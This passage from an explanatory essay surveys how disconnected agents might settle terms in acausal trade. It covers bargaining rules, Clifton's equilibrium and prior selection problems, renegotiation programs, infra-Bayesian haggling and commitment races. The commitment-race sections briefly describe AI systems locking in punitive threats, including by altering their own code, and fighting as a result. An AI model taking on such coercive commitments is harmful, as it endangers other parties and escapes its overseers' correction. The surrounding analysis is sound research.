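Two agents could also create a correlation instead of estimating one. Each would let its choice depend on the result of the same third computation, which would serve as a contract between them. An agent that had already learned what its partner does might still carry out its side, for the same reason an updateless agent would. But disconnected agents would have to settle on the same contract without discussing it.

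Allies in contact with each other can reach agreement by comparing heuristics, but the two sides of an acausal trade can't compare their records or merge their inductors. They also estimate different quantities, since the first agent needs to know how likely the second is to share if the first does, and the second needs to know the reverse.

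## Renegotiation programs and infra-Bayesian haggling: settling the terms

Suppose two agents can produce 10 units of value together and divide them as they like, except that the second agent can use at most 6. Each agent demands some amount. If the demands total at most 10, each agent gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. A disconnected agent would make its demand by adopting a policy of cooperating only if it predicts that its partner's terms leave it at least that much.

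The Nash bargaining solution gives each agent 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 6.25 and 3.75, in proportion to the most each could get, which is 10 and 6. Both rules look fair, but agents that follow different ones can lose everything:

| First agent's rule | Second agent's rule | Demands | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.25, 3.75 | 6.25, 3.75 |
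| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5, 3.75 | 5, 3.75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 6.25, 5 | 0, 0 |

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AI systems with this disagreement. Each has resolved to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, and they end up at war.

### Disagreeing about equilibria and about priors

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, distinguishes two ways such clashes arise. One is the *equilibrium selection problem*, in which a game has many equilibria and each player may follow a different one. In Clifton's asymmetric version of Chicken, played repeatedly, one fair-looking solution gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, and another gives them equal payoffs. The second player might also demand more because it can hurt the first more than the first can hurt it. The players can crash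 even if each follows an equilibrium strategy, because the strategies may belong to different equilibria.

The *prior selection problem* is that agents may start with different beliefs about each other's private information. Clifton's example is a threat that may be a bluff. Suppose the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It then gives in only if it thinks the threat is at least 20% likely to be real. If the target's estimate is 10% but the threatener believes it is 50%, a threatener that can commit to carrying out the threat will make it, the target will refuse, and the threatener will carry it out, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had a common prior and knew they shared it, the threatener could tell whether the target would give in, and would not make a threat that it would have to carry out.

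Clifton suggests that the designers of AI systems could agree in advance on an equilibrium, or on a procedure for forming common beliefs in high-stakes encounters, but disconnected agents have no designers who can meet. A commenter objected that both problems arise only when agents don't know who their partner is, and that outcomes should be fairly good if even one of them knows. However, acausal traders normally don't know who their partner is.

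### Programs that renegotiate

Players who can't agree on fair terms might still agree to make conflict less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies players who send representatives to play for them. Without assigning probabilities to how the representatives will play, the players look for new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off as the original ones would have. For example, two countries whose representatives would fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as a war would have.

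In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) apply the idea to programs that read each other's code. They define a *safe Pareto improvement* as a transformation of the players' programs that leaves no player worse off, whatever the original programs, and leaves at least one player better off for some original programs.

The simplest construction wraps each player's original, or *default*, program in a *renegotiation program*, which adds a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones.

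| Step | What the program does | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether the other program also renegotiates; if not, plays its default | The other program's code |
| 2 | Works out what the two defaults would do against each other | The other program's default |
| 3 | Applies both replacement rules to that outcome | The other program's rule |
| 4 | Plays its part in the new outcome if the rules agree, and otherwise sticks to its default action | Nothing further |

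In one example, two people want to meet and must choose the same one of three time slots. The first slot gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, the third gives 1 each, and a mismatch gives both 0. If each default picks its owner's favorite slot, the choices don't match. If both replacement rules turn a mismatch into a meeting in the third slot, both people get 1 instead of 0.

But the rules must name the same replacement, so the players could face the original bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of replacements. Suppose players can also randomize jointly over the slots. The first player might accept any improvement that gives the second at most 1, while the second accepts any that gives the first at most 1. The best outcome in both sets gives them 1 each. If the second player also accepts the first slot, the first player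 can still get 3.

A set may also depend on the other player's program. Otherwise, a player who added a modest fallback for stubborn partners might end up with that fallback against a generous partner. When the sets share several outcomes, a *selection function* picks an efficient one. Both programs need to use the same function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no conflict of interest over which function to use, because they can adjust their sets to compensate.

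### What renegotiation guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues define a game's *Pareto meet minimum* as the lowest payoff each player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, this is 1 for each player. The main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, players who would otherwise get less can switch to programs that guarantee everyone at least their Pareto meet minimum payoff, and no player expects to lose by switching.

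The extra outcomes that a player accepts give its partner no more than what the partner would have got anyway or the partner's own minimum, whichever is larger, so accepting them doesn't reward the partner for being stubborn. Players need not know which program their partner uses, but they must be certain that their partner won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding the extra outcomes won't make the partner's set less favorable to them. Two further assumptions are that everyone knows all the payoffs and that an indifferent player chooses the more accommodating program.

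Finnveden has challenged the second belief, on the grounds that a partner that knows it can count on a fallback has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, thinks the fallback could be made conditional on the partner not doing this, but has not yet confirmed that this fix works formally.

The guarantee is also weak in some games. In the game with 10 units, the least the first agent can get in an efficient division is 4, and the least the second can get is 0. In share-or-keep, it is efficient for one agent to share while the other keeps, so the minimum for each agent is 2, which is less than the 3 each gets if both keep. Renegotiation limits the damage when a clash is worse than giving in completely, but it does not ensure that agents make a trade they would otherwise miss.

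Disconnected agents face a more basic obstacle, because the first three steps all require reading the partner's code. The improvement is safe because programs with full access work from the same information and reach the same conclusion. An agent that relies on a guess could switch to the fallback when its partner does not. In the scheduling game, suppose both defaults would have chosen the first slot, but the second player wrongly predicts a clash and moves to the third. Both then get nothing instead of 3 and 1. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) constructs safe improvements using commitments that others can check only afterwards, but even these are unavailable to agents who never learn what their partner did.

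### Decisions by worst case

In another proposal, agents discover the terms through repeated play. It uses *infra-Bayesianism*, part of Vanessa Kosoy's research program on the mathematics of learning agents. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what will happen, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, and it leaves open which one applies. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set.

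For example, suppose an agent's hypothesis in share-or-keep is that its partner shares with probability between 0.2 and 0.9, whatever the agent does. In the worst case, sharing is worth 2.4 and keeping 3.4, so the agent keeps. Now suppose the hypothesis is instead that the partner shares with probability at least 0.8 if the agent shares, with no prediction if the agent keeps. In the worst case, sharing is then worth 3.6 and keeping 3, so the agent shares.

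This second hypothesis needs no value for *r*, which other theories struggled to define. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses of this kind, which predict only what follows a recommended action. However, the agent now evaluates keeping as if the partner would certainly keep too, without any evidence that it would. Such caution can lower the agent's payoff. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two gambles whose odds may change every round within known limits. It always takes the one with the better worst case, even if the other keeps paying more.

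### How agents haggle

Because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true without describing the partner completely, an agent does not need a full model of a partner as complex as itself. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post based on Kosoy's idea, uses this to avoid the grain-of-truth problem without a shared oracle. The agents may have different priors and different lists of hypotheses. In a repeated game, each agent follows this procedure:

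1. Discard every hypothesis that experience has contradicted.
2. Find the remaining hypotheses that promise the highest payoff.
3. Pick one of these at random, weighted by the prior.
4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow the policy until experience contradicts the hypothesis, then start again.

The list always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, which nothing can contradict. In share-or-keep, this hypothesis promises 3.

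An agent's *demand* is the payoff it expects under its current hypothesis. Two agents in repeated share-or-keep might both begin with the hypothesis that the other always shares, so each expects 5 from keeping. Both keep, and each sees that it was wrong. They might next try the hypothesis that the other shares in nine rounds out of ten, which lowers each demand to 4.8, and find that this is wrong too.

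As long as the game cannot satisfy both demands, at least one agent's hypothesis must eventually fail, and that agent lowers its demand. If demands fall in small steps, they should first become compatible close to a Pareto-optimal outcome. The agents then stop, because neither sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis. Similar agents would probably reach 4 each. If the first agent runs out of ambitious hypotheses somewhat sooner, they might settle on 3.6 and 4.2. The outcome is only typically efficient, because if the first agent lowers its demand much faster, it may fall back on the hypothesis that anything can happen and keep that hypothesis forever, leaving both with 3.

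The agents must make compatible demands and also start the same pattern of play at the same time. The post therefore gives them *password* hypotheses, each of which says that if the agent plays a certain sequence of moves, the other will play its part in an efficient pattern for as long as the agent does too. If both agents have many passwords of varied lengths, they should eventually finish a password at the same moment and settle into the pattern.

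With three players, haggling can stop too early. In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie can get 3, 3 and 1 if they ask for exactly those amounts. They all start by asking for 3 and get nothing. When they lower their demands to 2, Alice and Bob get 2 each and stop, while Charlie gets nothing, although all three could have done better.

### What has been proved

The post proves a guarantee for a single agent. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, its average payoff approaches at least the payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. The proof requires that the agent can always return to the starting point of a hypothesis, which excludes partners who never forgive a defection. It also covers only hypotheses about which moves are possible, not how probable they are.

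Two haggling agents are conjectured to reach a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome, or else one of them gets only what it can guarantee itself. In a later review, Kosoy wrote that the argument for convergence was still informal and not yet a rigorous conjecture. Kosoy did report that every two-player game has at least one Pareto-optimal outcome at which haggling can stop, but did not know whether this holds for more players.

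Later work has mostly studied single learners. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* bounds how much a learner loses when an adversary may choose any distribution its hypothesis allows. The 2026 paper on reinforcement learning implements infra-Bayesian agents for simple problems in which one round does not affect the next, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation learning requires in a similar setting. These results strengthen the theory behind haggling, but they do not show that two haggling agents converge.

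### Repetition without observation

Haggling works only if agents see each other's moves. A disconnected agent never observes anything that contradicts its first hypothesis, that its partner always shares. Two such agents would stick to their initial demands of 5 and play "keep" in every round.

Causally disconnected agents would have to imagine the rounds of haggling. Kosoy hopes to extend haggling to single games between agents with transparent code, along the lines of Demski's logical time, in which less-considered versions of a game serve as its past. A disconnected agent could similarly simulate a long negotiation between itself and a model of its partner, then carry out its side of the result. But the terms depend on both agents' priors, the order in which they try hypotheses, and their random choices. An agent that guesses any of these wrongly may arrive at different terms from its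 partner.

How much this matters depends on what the agents do with their conclusions. Suppose each agent's simulation ends with terms that favor it, under which it shares 80% of the time and its partner always shares. If both agents carry out their side of their own terms, each gets 3.8, only slightly less than 4. If each shares only when it predicts that its partner accepts its terms, neither shares and each gets 3.

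A preference for simple hypotheses might help because, according to the post, haggling is likely to favor simple outcomes, which may also be Schelling points. Mutual sharing is an obvious candidate in share-or-keep. But in the game with 10 units, agents could still disagree about whether the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is simpler.

### Commitment races

Agents who can predict each other well may still have a reason not to. Suppose the first agent in the game with 10 units resolves to demand 9 before it thinks about the second. If the second agent works this out, its best response is to demand 1. It would have done better by resolving to demand 6 first, which would have left the first agent with 4. Each agent gains by fixing its demand before it learns the other's, but if both do so, both get nothing.

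Kokotajlo calls this a *commitment race*. The race depends on how much each agent knows about the other when it commits, not on who acts first by the clock, so causally disconnected agents can race too. An acausal partner bases its decision on a prediction of the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further. Adopting an updateless decision theory early is like making many such commitments at once.

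One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they have thought enough to do so. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, and that acausal partners would find such commitments especially credible. Kokotajlo thought commitment races might be a serious problem, particularly if acausal trade is real.

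Another reply is that an agent can adopt a policy of refusing unfair demands, so that nobody gains by making them. But the policy deters only agents that expected it when they committed to their demands. An agent that expected a more compliant partner may already have locked in an unfair demand.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its partner until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now defends only the weaker claim that the solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

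Renegotiation has a similar aim, since it lets an agent commit to both an ambitious demand and a fallback. But DiGiovanni warns that agents may lock in commitments that rule out a fallback before they have considered one. Haggling may even encourage the commitment race, because an agent whose prior contains more ambitious hypotheses lowers its demand more slowly and tends to get better terms.

Refusing to think about a partner also has a drawback specific to acausal trade. An agent that refuses cannot be influenced by its partner's demands, but it has no basis for estimating *q* and *r*, so it cannot tell whether sharing is worthwhile.
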